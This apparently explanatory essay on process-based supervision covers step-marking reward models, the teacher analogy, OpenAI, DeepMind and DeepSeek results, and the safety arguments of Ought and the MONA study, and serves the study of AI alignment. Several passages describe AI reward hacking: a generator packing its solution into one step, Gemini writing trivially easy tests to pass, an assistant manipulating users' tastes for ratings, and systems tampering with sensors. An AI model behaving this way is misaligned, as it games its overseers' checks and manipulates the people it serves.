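# Grading shown work: the teacher analogy for process-based supervision of AI

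## The comparison with a teacher, and where it comes from

Process-based supervision trains AI systems, or chooses among their outputs, by judging each step of their reasoning instead of only the final answer. Researchers have worked on it mostly with language models, which are AI systems that write text, and mostly on school and competition mathematics. In that setting, the method resembles a teacher giving marks for working, and people often use this comparison to explain it.

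Hunter Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a July talk to the OpenAI Forum, used the very small example "x squared equals four, what's x?" His slide showed the same solution twice, once with a single thumbs up for the correct final answer and once with each step marked separately, some of them as wrong. It is easy to invent such a solution. A pupil might read the exponent as "times two", write 2x = 4, and halve both sides to get x = 2. This misses x = −2, but two squared is four, so anyone who checks only the answer will mark it correct. The mistake shows only when the pupil solves x squared equals nine the same way and gets 4.5.

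Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of a piece of reasoning or work. The steps can be judged only if the model writes them down, and the text in which it does so, before or alongside its answer, is its chain of thought. Language models did much better at mathematics when people asked them for a chain of thought. Lightman attributes this partly to extra computation, since the model no longer has to answer immediately, and partly to the request steering the model towards the more careful kind of internet writing it was trained on.

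The feedback can come from people, but people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate their judgements. The reward model scores the first model's outputs. Researchers use the scores either to pick the best of several outputs or to train the first model by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper behind the talk, distinguishes two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether final answers were correct, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on every step.

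The term "process reward model" has since acquired more than one meaning. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the label on a step depends on whether that step is correct, not necessarily on whether the model is on the right path. Other researchers, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), use the term for a model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The difference is like that between a teacher who ticks a line because it follows from the line above and one who ticks it because pupils who write that line usually get the question right.

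Real models also reach right answers through wrong steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on its final answers. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day; how many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the correct answer, 12. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, call the example "lemon-picked", meaning chosen for being bad. They call the fault trace error, and measure it as the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

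In this comparison, the model is the pupil, its chain of thought is the working, whoever or whatever judges the steps is the teacher, and the reward is the mark. Human labellers and a reward model share the teacher's role. The labellers first mark a batch of solutions, and the reward model then learns to mark as they do, much as a chief examiner trains assistants who go on to mark most of the scripts. The pupil may not learn from the marks. In the experiments of Lightman and colleagues, the reward model only picked the best of many finished solutions, and the model that wrote them was not trained on the scores.

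### Who makes the comparison

The texts that set out process-based supervision do not use the comparison with a teacher. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), a post for the research organisation Ought, takes its examples of trusting a process from engineering and science. Engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Programmers expect an algorithm to do what they want because they can reason about each function and line. Archaeologists trust their date for the first stone tools because they can date the surrounding sediment using iron-bearing minerals, which preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time.

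None of these is much like a marked exercise. A mathematics teacher has an answer book, and reads the working as well because a right answer can mislead. There is no answer book for the age of a stone tool, and Ought's post is mainly about questions of that sort, where the result comes too late or never, such as forecasts over decades or government policy. The post also uses "process" to mean more than a pupil's working. It means breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, then collecting human demonstrations or feedback for each. To find out whether iron supplements will help or hurt you, for example, you would define the question, search for papers, discard weak or irrelevant studies, and combine the rest. Someone has to design that procedure before anyone can mark the steps, and the teacher analogy leaves out this design work.

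The idea then spread among a fairly small group of researchers. Jonathan Uesato commented on a draft of the post, and later in 2022 he and his colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built on both the post and that comparison. They write of "graded" and "misgraded" solutions, but the misgrading comes from an automatic check on final answers, and their main text makes no comparison with a teacher. Neither does the explanatory text of OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which defines process supervision as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

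The comparison of the model to a pupil appeared earlier. Nye and colleagues gave the title *Show your work* to a 2021 paper on having language models write out intermediate computation, and Lightman in his talk describes asking a model to "show its work". He came close to the teacher comparison only once, when a listener asked during the question period how the method could extend to proofs. Lightman replied that harder mathematics needs more expert judges, who are hard to find, and that the project had ended up with mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted a job "kind of like TAing" that paid a little more. A TA, or teaching assistant, is typically a graduate student who helps to teach undergraduates and marks their problem sets. Lightman was therefore comparing the labellers to teachers, but he did not claim in that reply that a model learns from marks as an undergraduate does.

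The audience took the comparison further than the speaker had. The host told Lightman that she was always urging her son, who was about to start eighth grade, to "honor the process" and validate his steps instead of rushing to the answer, and that the talk had validated her mothering. The chief learning officer of Khan Academy, which was using language models as mathematics tutors, sent in a question that treated the model as the tutor rather than the pupil. She wrote that getting 78 or even 92 per cent of problems right was not good enough for learners, but that process models appealed to her because students walk through steps.

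Uesato and colleagues had also cast the model as the teacher. Their paper mentions education several times, and each time a machine explains and a person learns. Wrong working is a problem because a student will read it. They write that an answer without an understandable explanation "may often confuse more than it explains", and that bad working is easy to filter out when it leads to a wrong answer but much harder to catch when it leads to a right one.

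Later explainers emphasize marking, though not always carefully. A*STAR's *Points for the work, not just the answer* (2025), an article from Singapore's public research agency, refers to school marking in its headline. But the only teacher in the article's text is a good one who explains things without tangents, and this teacher represents the model. The headline also fits the method poorly, because the points for the work depend on the answer. Fangkai Jiao and colleagues have a model complete the same partial solution in several ways, see which attempts reach the correct answer, and rank the intermediate steps accordingly, without a person judging whether each step is sound.

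People came to use the teacher comparison to explain the research. No one in this line of research argues that grading steps will work on models because it works on children.

### Evidence from classrooms

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old whose school used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through a sequence of exercises and tests. An aide checked their answers against a key, and pupils needed 80 per cent to move on. Benny had completed more units than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

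Erlwanger asked Benny to explain what he was doing. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the numerator and denominator and then put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. He saw no problem with 4/11 and 11/4 both becoming 1.5. To calculate with decimals, he treated the digits as whole numbers and then counted off as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. This method is correct for multiplication, and he got 0.024 for 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, but it fails for addition, where he gave 0.3 + 0.4 as 0.07. Anyone who marked a page of his multiplication by the answers alone would have concluded that he understood decimals.

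The key also caused errors in the other direction. Benny knew that he would lose the mark if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2. He was right that the two are equal, but he inferred from this that his other answers were also correct and that the key just had different versions of them. He called finding the key's version "a wild goose chase". When he scored below 80 per cent, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. Erlwanger blamed, among other things, a testing programme that "rewards correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained".

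Benny's case is about as close as a classroom comes to the x squared example. But a single case cannot separate the effects of the marking from those of the fill-in-the-blank exercises and the lack of conversation with the teacher, which Erlwanger also criticized. Attention to Benny's reasoning also didn't correct his mistakes quickly. Erlwanger visited the school twice a week for eight weeks of interviews and remedial work. Five weeks later, Benny could write 29/10 as 2.9, but he still thought that 0.3 plus 0.4 was 0.07.

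Numbers have to come from research on tutoring. In the lecture *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, Kurt VanLehn (2011) sorts computer tutors by how often they respond. The lecture draws on his review of the experiments from the same year. With an answer-based tutor, the student works on paper, types in the result and learns whether it is right. A step-based tutor responds to each line of the solution, such as an equation or vector in a physics problem. A wrong answer after a long chain of inferences leaves the student guessing where the mistake was, which is the reason to expect step-based tutors to do better. Lightman and colleagues give the same reason for process supervision. The effects in the table are in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing results across different tests.

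| Comparison in VanLehn's review | Number of effects | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based tutor against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based tutor against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 |
| Human tutor against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 |
| Step-based tutor against answer-based tutor | 2 | 0.40 |
| Human tutor against step-based tutor | 10 | 0.21 |

The figures 0.31 and 0.76 come from separate sets of studies, so the large gap between them is only indirect evidence for step-by-step feedback. Only two results in the review compare answer-based and step-based tutors directly, and only one of those was statistically reliable. A later experiment by VanLehn and colleagues provides stronger evidence. In university classes, a step-based tutor for algebra word problems beat an answer-based one by 0.84 standard deviations, though each was a complete system and they may have differed in more than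 the feedback. Step-based tutors also give hints, so none of these figures isolates the effect of marking.

In school mathematics the effects are smaller. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper pooled 26 reports on intelligent tutoring systems, which include step-based tutors, and found average effects between 0.01 and 0.09. Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. VanLehn compared tutored students with students who got the same content without a tutor, whereas most of the studies in Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review used ordinary classroom teaching, which already includes a teacher. Step feedback can therefore be much better than no feedback but add little to a competent lesson.

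In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a later chapter written for a forum on teaching robots and software agents, VanLehn finds that tutors are good at noticing that a student has gone wrong but rarely know what misconception lies behind the error. They usually teach no better when someone tells them, and mostly just teach the correct thing again. This limitation matters less for step marking in AI, because the labeller only has to find the wrong step, not explain it. VanLehn expected that people instructing machines would have to make up their own exercises, because "a school for bots with homework assignments seems highly unlikely", but the OpenAI labellers marked solutions to about 12,000 set problems.

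## How step marking works and what it achieved

The 12,000 problems behind OpenAI's labels came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems whose final answers a computer can check. Lightman and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4 that had learned only to predict the next piece of text. They gave it extra training on mathematical writing, collected solutions that reached the correct answer, and trained it briefly on those. This last stage was meant to make the model put each step on a new line so that people could mark the lines one by one. They called the result the generator and used it unchanged for the rest of the experiment.

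Labellers then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Positive steps were correct and reasonable, and negative ones were incorrect or unreasonable. Neutral steps were ambiguous, such as those that were technically valid but a poor idea, and the researchers could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative. Lightman and colleagues explain in an appendix that the labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Like a teacher who has only the answers at the back of the book, they could tell that a solution had gone wrong but had to find where themselves.

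The labellers stopped at the first error, which kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of feedback carry the same information about a fully correct solution. When a solution contains a mistake, both show that it exists, but only process supervision shows where. Stopping early also saves labour, because someone judging a solution without an answer to check against must look for the first mistake anyway. Schoolteachers often read on and give credit for sound work that follows from an early slip, but the reward model received no labels for such work.

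The researchers mostly gave labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current process reward model (PRM) rated highly. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, whereas obvious blunders teach a reward model little. The researchers retrained the PRM several times as labels came in. The finished dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about eleven per solution. It includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, which left 500 for testing.

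### From step labels to a score

A PRM is a language model that reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts whether the step is correct. Training raises the probability it gives to the label that the human chose. In one pass through a new solution, the trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct.

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues needed a single number for each. They used the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated by multiplying the step probabilities together. A solution whose three steps get 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 scores

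0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.90.

A solution with two excellent steps and one bad one scores

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.39.

The average of those last three numbers is 0.79, which would be far too generous, since a single wrong step can ruin a solution.

Multiplication also lowers the scores of long solutions. Ten steps is a normal length in PRM800K, but ten sound steps at 0.97 each score only 0.74, slightly less than a three-step solution with one doubtful step (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.76 = 0.745). Some penalty is reasonable because a longer solution has more places to go wrong, but few teachers would take marks off a pupil for writing out the algebra in full. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a "slight bias" against longer solutions. They also consider scoring a solution by its weakest step, which would give the ten-step solution 0.97.

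The outcome reward model (ORM) needed no human labels. The researchers trained it on 100 solutions per problem, using automatic checks of the final answers as labels. Its prediction at the end of a solution is the solution's score. They then tested both reward models by best-of-N, in which the generator produces N solutions to a problem and the reward model selects the one it scores highest.

### Grade-school problems

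The earlier DeepMind comparison by Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters. Their main process-based model learned by imitating the human-written solutions that come with the dataset, not from step marks. It was more like a pupil who studies worked examples than one who gets marked homework back.

The researchers gave the outcome-based model only five worked examples, in its prompt. They had it generate 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those that reached the correct answer, and repeated the cycle. In the first two rows of the table, each model answers by majority vote, giving the most common final answer among 96 attempts. In the other rows, a reward model helps choose the answer.

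| How the model learned | How it chose its answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples, then final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples, then ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
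| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models got almost the same number of answers wrong, though the outcome-based one needed only a final answer for each training question, while the other needed a full solution. But the outcome-based model, which wrote the face-mask solution, had a much higher trace error.

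Uesato and colleagues emphasize the gap between 12.4% trace error for a model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for their best process-based method. But the two models differed in several ways, and only the 3.8% model had first imitated human solutions. A model that imitated human solutions and then learned from final answers alone had a trace error of 3.7% with ORM selection, so much of the improvement seems to come from the worked examples rather than the step marks. The measurements are also noisy. They used 200 problems per model, and the 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

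In the last row, the model did learn from step marking. At each point it proposed 96 possible next steps, the PRM picked the best, and the model continued from there. The researchers then trained the model on the finished solutions. It did no better than the model that learned from ORM scores, but this was hardly a fair test of step marking, because the PRM had learned from only 1,560 marked solutions and had started out as a copy of the ORM.

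The two reward models also behaved more alike than their training would suggest. The ORM makes a prediction after every step, and its training label for each step is whether the final answer was correct. Yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The ORM is like a classroom assistant who has seen only pupils' totals but learns to mark much as a line-by-line marker would.

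### Competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback, and they found a clear gap in final answers as well. The table shows the share of problems for which each method chose a solution with the correct answer. The methods chose from 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH and from 100 on the other tests, which are recent American exams that the researchers picked to see whether the result held on fresh questions.

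| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM's lead over the ORM was 29 problems out of 500, and it grew as the number of solutions per problem increased. A larger set contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that look convincing, and the PRM was better at avoiding these. The PRM also did best on all the fresh exams. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat majority voting only on the AMC competition papers. These tests are small, and the PRM's lead over majority voting in AP Calculus was three questions.

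The MATH result doesn't isolate the effect of step marking, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing but wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the feedback differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large PRM as the marker. Models pretrained with about 200 times less computation than GPT-4 wrote up to 200 solutions per problem. One reward model learned from the large PRM's marks on each step, a second from its verdict on the whole solution, and a third from an automatic check of the final answer.

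Step marks did best at every size of training set. The large PRM's whole-solution verdicts came next, ahead of the answer check, presumably because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. In his talk, Lightman attributed part of the gap between step marks and the answer check to these false positives and the rest to the detail in step-by-step feedback, adding that "a lot more data" might close it. This experiment is the study's best evidence that step marks make a better reward model, but the marker was a machine, so it measures how well small models learn from another model's marks.

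The researchers also used the small models to test whether showing labellers convincing mistakes had helped. They scored 1,000 solutions per problem with a small PRM, then filled 80% of the training set with the most convincing wrong-answer solutions and 20% with the most convincing of the remaining solutions. They estimated that this made each label 2.6 times as useful as uniform sampling did. When they kept retraining the small PRM as labels came in, training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the results were no better.

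The generator never learned from any of these marks, so the 78.2% shows only that the 1,860 solutions usually included a good one and that the PRM could usually find it. Most people would take the teacher comparison to be about how marking changes a pupil, which the study did not test. Lightman described this as an open question in his talk, and found it a conundrum that a model could learn to point out wrong steps in mathematics and still write them.

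### Training on final answers

By early 2025, newer models had surpassed the earlier MATH scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model of the same name, reports 97.3% on the same 500 test problems, with one attempt at each. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on automatic checks. For mathematics, these covered only whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. R1-Zero scored 95.9%. A stronger starting model explains part of the progress since 2023. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, already scored 90.2%.

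The training method is a very pure form of outcome supervision. The model writes 16 solutions to a question, and each receives a reward r. The method then calculates how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

If four of the 16 are correct and all follow the format, a correct solution gets +1.73 and an incorrect one gets −0.58. Every step gets its solution's score, so a good step is penalized when the final answer is wrong, and a bad step is rewarded when the answer is right. Over many problems, these errors evidently average out enough for the model to improve. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a harder American competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But these scores count only final answers, so they do not show how often the working was sound. R1-Zero's working was also hard to read and sometimes mixed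 English with Chinese.

DeepSeek tried PRMs and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since models may do it badly and people cannot do it at scale. Once a reward model supplies the reward, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the rest of the training process. DeepSeek objected to training on PRM scores, but found PRMs good at choosing among finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

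### Can totals replace step marks?

A theoretical result from the following month helps explain how a model could do without step marks. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two sets of recorded attempts at a task. One set includes the true reward for every step, while the other includes only the sum of those rewards for each attempt. They show that a learner can often recover the missing step rewards from the sums.

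Imagine a teacher who has lost the marks for individual steps and has only the totals. A script with steps a and b got 1 mark, one with b and c got 1, and one with a and c got 2. Steps a and c must be worth 1 mark each, and b nothing. Real data are noisy, so the method of Jia and colleagues looks for the step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals. With high probability, the error in predicting how well a new way of acting will do is at most a constant times

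H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage and is large if the new way of acting often takes steps that are rare in the data.

A learner might overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount, so that the totals still fit. Such errors show up if many different attempts pass through the same situation, because the same early part then appears with many different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination don't cancel in another. The data therefore need to cover only the individual steps, not every whole sequence, which can be a far weaker requirement. For example, the data might be split evenly between two options at each of ten steps. A learner that always takes the first option then takes it only twice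 as often as it appears in the data at any one step, but its complete sequence is 1,024 times as common as in the data.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon H is the number of steps. To keep the error fixed, their bound requires the sample size n to grow with the cube of H, so ten steps could require 1,000 times as many samples as one step. This is an upper limit, and the actual increase may be much smaller.

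The theorem's implications for language models are less clear. A model's situation is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation, and the advantage of covering steps instead of sequences largely disappears. Jia and colleagues note this when they discuss a method that trains on individual tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. In the example of x squared equals four, the wrong working gets full marks for its answer, and no calculation from such totals will show that the steps were bad. The theorem is about earning a high total and does not guarantee low trace error.

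In a plain-language summary of the paper, the research institute IAIFI compares a teacher who corrects every line of algebra with one who hands back only a grade. It treats systems like DeepSeek-R1 as "early confirmations of the theorem". That goes too far because the coverage condition fits text poorly.

The theorem applies to attempts that someone has already recorded, and the same researchers soon found an exception for learners that gather their own data as they go. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an efficient method for many such problems, but they also construct a two-step problem where seeing only total rewards makes learning much harder. The number of attempts the learner needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the reward, compared with only the square of that number when it sees the reward for each step.

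### Training on step marks

Cheng, Li and colleagues trained generators on a PRM's scores, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the generator scored 49.3% when trained on step marks, 48.3% when trained on final answers, and 53.3% when trained on both. Training on both required answers to only a tenth of the problems.

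The 49.3% comes from a checkpoint saved before reward hacking began. As Cheng and colleagues explain in *Stop Summation* (2025), reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow it, and with a PRM this made training collapse almost at once. A flawed solution with steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 totals 2.0, while a sound one with steps scored 0.9 and 0.8 totals only 1.7 because it has fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues used the lowest future reward instead of the sum, which gives the flawed solution 0.2 and the sound one 0.8.

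The generator also learned to exploit other loopholes. *Logs of PURE*, the team's training records, describes a variant that compared rewards step by step in a way that favoured answers with fewer steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one extremely long step. A pupil who loses marks for each doubtful line could do the same by putting everything on one line. The records also show that such results can be unstable. The average fell from 53.3% to 50.9% when the model was trained with answers to all 8,000 training problems instead of 800. The one-point difference between step marks and final answers is therefore best treated as a tie.

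Other papers change what the marks measure. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) criticizes most existing PRMs for ignoring how steps depend on one another. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) gives credit for the sound steps at the start of a solution, treating them as subgoals already achieved. This addresses a problem with answer-only training, which penalizes good opening steps when the final answer is wrong.

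Proofs have no final answer to look up, so marking the reasoning is the only option unless the model writes in a formal language that a computer can check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains one model to find faults in proofs and uses its judgements to train the model that writes them. Because the verifier sometimes reports faults that do not exist, the researchers also check its criticisms, which they call meta-verification. The proof-writing model also earns reward for finding and fixing problems in its own proof before submitting it. Later work on grading proofs in ordinary language includes *ProofVerifier* (2026).

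As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to check, so the researchers spend more computation on verification. This lets them label the difficult proofs without human annotators and use those labels to improve the verifier. The writer is trained on the verifier's scores, so here the pupil finally learns from the marks. In January 2025, DeepSeek had kept learned markers out of its training for mathematics, where it could check the answers. By November it was training a model to write proofs, and it used a learned marker's judgements to do so.

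## Why marking steps was expected to make AI safer

Researchers wanted process supervision to make AI safer as well as to improve scores, but they used the name for three different proposals. Ought wanted to build AI systems from components whose roles people understand. OpenAI wanted to mark each step of a model's reasoning as right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues, and others after them, wanted to reward each action for how good it looks in advance, not for what happens later.

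The teacher analogy fits OpenAI's proposal best, because its labellers check lines of working much as a teacher does. Ought's proposal is closer to an engineer approving the parts of a machine. Rewarding actions in advance is more like a grant committee that scores applications and never hears how the projects turned out.

### Building from parts people understand

Ought argues that nobody can specify a goal such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers therefore train on proxies, such as ratings or profits, which do not fully separate what is good from what only seems good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising the proxy. Ought expects that systems will eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that raises the proxy more easily than doing the job.

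Ought proposes to stop training the whole system on its results. Instead, each component would have a role that people understand, and its developers would need good arguments that it fulfils that role. Dividing a system into parts is not enough. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has separate networks for representing the position, predicting how it will change and choosing moves. But its developers trained them together to earn the highest reward, so the network that looks like a model of the game may not work in a way people can interpret.

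In 2022, Ought wrote that AI systems were not yet good at gaming people's measures. Ought gives Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for anything new in its argument, and Christiano has since become more worried. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. In September 2026, Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He warned that most people could die, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks.

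Ought also expected process supervision to steer AI towards more useful abilities. Developers can easily collect results on whether people keep watching videos, whether a short conversation persuades them, or what happens in the next 30 minutes, but not on policies that take decades to play out. Training on outcomes would therefore make AI good at persuasion before it could help much with policy. But process supervision requires people to know what a good process looks like, and often they don't. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a program can improve a computer chip's layout using measurements of power consumption and area, while supervising the process would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

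Developers might also abandon a process-based system after building it. Ought describes both process-based and outcome-based designs as "attractors", meaning that they are hard to move away from once entrenched. The pull towards outcomes arises because adjusting every part of a system to raise its overall performance almost always works, but gradually strips the parts of their separate meanings. The pull towards process depends on the system reviewing proposed changes to itself and rejecting any that would improve performance but blur a component's role. Ought concedes that this second pull seems much narrower, since it works only within individual systems and needs a fairly clear line between parts that have a role of their own and parts that don't.

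One commenter on Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* asked why developers would build in such a rule when they would face strong pressure to optimize the whole system for results. The commenter thought cost was more likely to keep systems modular. For example, a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network, and many other products could share the cost of training both. The record so far supports the commenter's doubt about the rule. Ought notes that end-to-end training replaced more structured systems in vision and language, and DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero in mathematics by grading its final answers.

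In another comment, a reader questioned whether complex modular systems are easier to understand. Someone who knows what result developers trained a system for, and in what environment, can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. This objection is fair for modular systems too large for anyone to grasp, but knowing that a system learned to raise a score doesn't tell you how it does so, which was Ought's worry.

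### Marking reasoning as right or wrong

Lightman and colleagues cite Ought on the danger of proxies but propose a simpler remedy, which is to reward the reasoning directly by marking each step. A model trained this way should learn to reason in ways that people endorse and can follow more easily. The researchers warn that a model trained on outcomes could, in the worst case, learn to exploit the reward and become misaligned, pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument assumes that the written steps reflect the computation behind the answer.

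They also argue that developers would have a selfish reason to adopt the method. Making an AI system safer sometimes makes it perform worse, which researchers call an alignment tax. A company under pressure to release the most capable model may be unwilling to accept this loss. But the process reward model picked more correct solutions than the outcome reward model, so Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. They limit this conclusion to mathematics and say it is unknown how broadly the result will generalize.

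Mathematics may well be a special case, because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other domains bad behaviour can improve the result. If an assistant can raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users, a method that prevents manipulation will lower those ratings, so the alignment tax will be positive where safety matters. The OpenAI study also did not train its generator on the marks, so it could not show that marking steps makes a model reason more safely.

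Once a model trains on a reward model's step marks, those marks become another proxy. In *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained only on a process reward model's scores soon scored much higher, but its final answers hardly became more accurate. One of its solutions, neatly set out in steps, scored highly despite a fundamental reasoning error.

### Approving actions in advance

Uesato and colleagues also make a safety argument that has little to do with whether reasoning is correct. They imagine an assistant that interacts with the same users repeatedly. If developers train it to maximize total satisfaction, it may shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for instance because they are more predictable.

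Suppose the assistant recommends music. On Monday it can suggest something that suits the user's present taste, which the user rates 8 out of 10, or something that nudges them towards more formulaic music, which they rate 6. After the first choice, the next four recommendations get 7 each. After the nudge, they get 9 each, because the user has become easier to please. The totals are

8 + (4 × 7) = 36 without the nudge, and 6 + (4 × 9) = 42 with it.

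Training on the total therefore favours the nudge. Under step-wise approval, Monday's recommendation is credited only with Monday's rating, so the nudge loses 6 to 8. The later 9s count only towards the later recommendations.

The assistant might still change someone's taste by accident, but training would no longer push it to do so. Developers could instead look for manipulation and penalize it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for manipulation developers can detect, and it is hard to tell whether a system has influenced someone's preferences. They say the argument still needed empirical testing, which their own experiments on word problems could not provide.

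Holden Karnofsky describes a similar method in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). Developers ask the AI for a plan that looks good to humans and reward it if people judge that the plan makes sense, regardless of how well it later works. The AI could then gain reward by misleading the person who reads the plan, but not by manipulating the wider world. Karnofsky considers the reader's approval much simpler to protect.

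Steven Byrnes (2023) writes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that process-based supervision does not require anyone to follow the AI's reasoning, which he understood only after a long exchange with Karnofsky. The AI could think for five hours in a way nobody can interpret and then propose sending an email, as long as it had no contact with the outside world while thinking. Overseers would judge some proposals before anyone carried them out, and each judgement would apply only to what the AI had done since its previous step. A teacher who worked like this would ignore the pupil's rough work and mark only the next thing the pupil proposed to do.

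### The MONA experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after + …

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. MONA replaces all the later terms with an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

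reward now + approval.

Training optimizes only one step ahead, but the AI can still learn to carry out long plans if the overseer, who can look further ahead, sees the point of each step.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI needs at least two actions to get an undeserved reward. Step marks do not prevent this if ordinary reinforcement learning also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The AI then learns a process that looks good and also sets up a high reward later. Farquhar and colleagues isolated this effect in their two experiments with language models by giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards and changing only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

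In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. One problem asked for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, they can all be correct, but a program that always answers "true" will pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write such easy tests, and it received high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA received less reward but did better on the withheld tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

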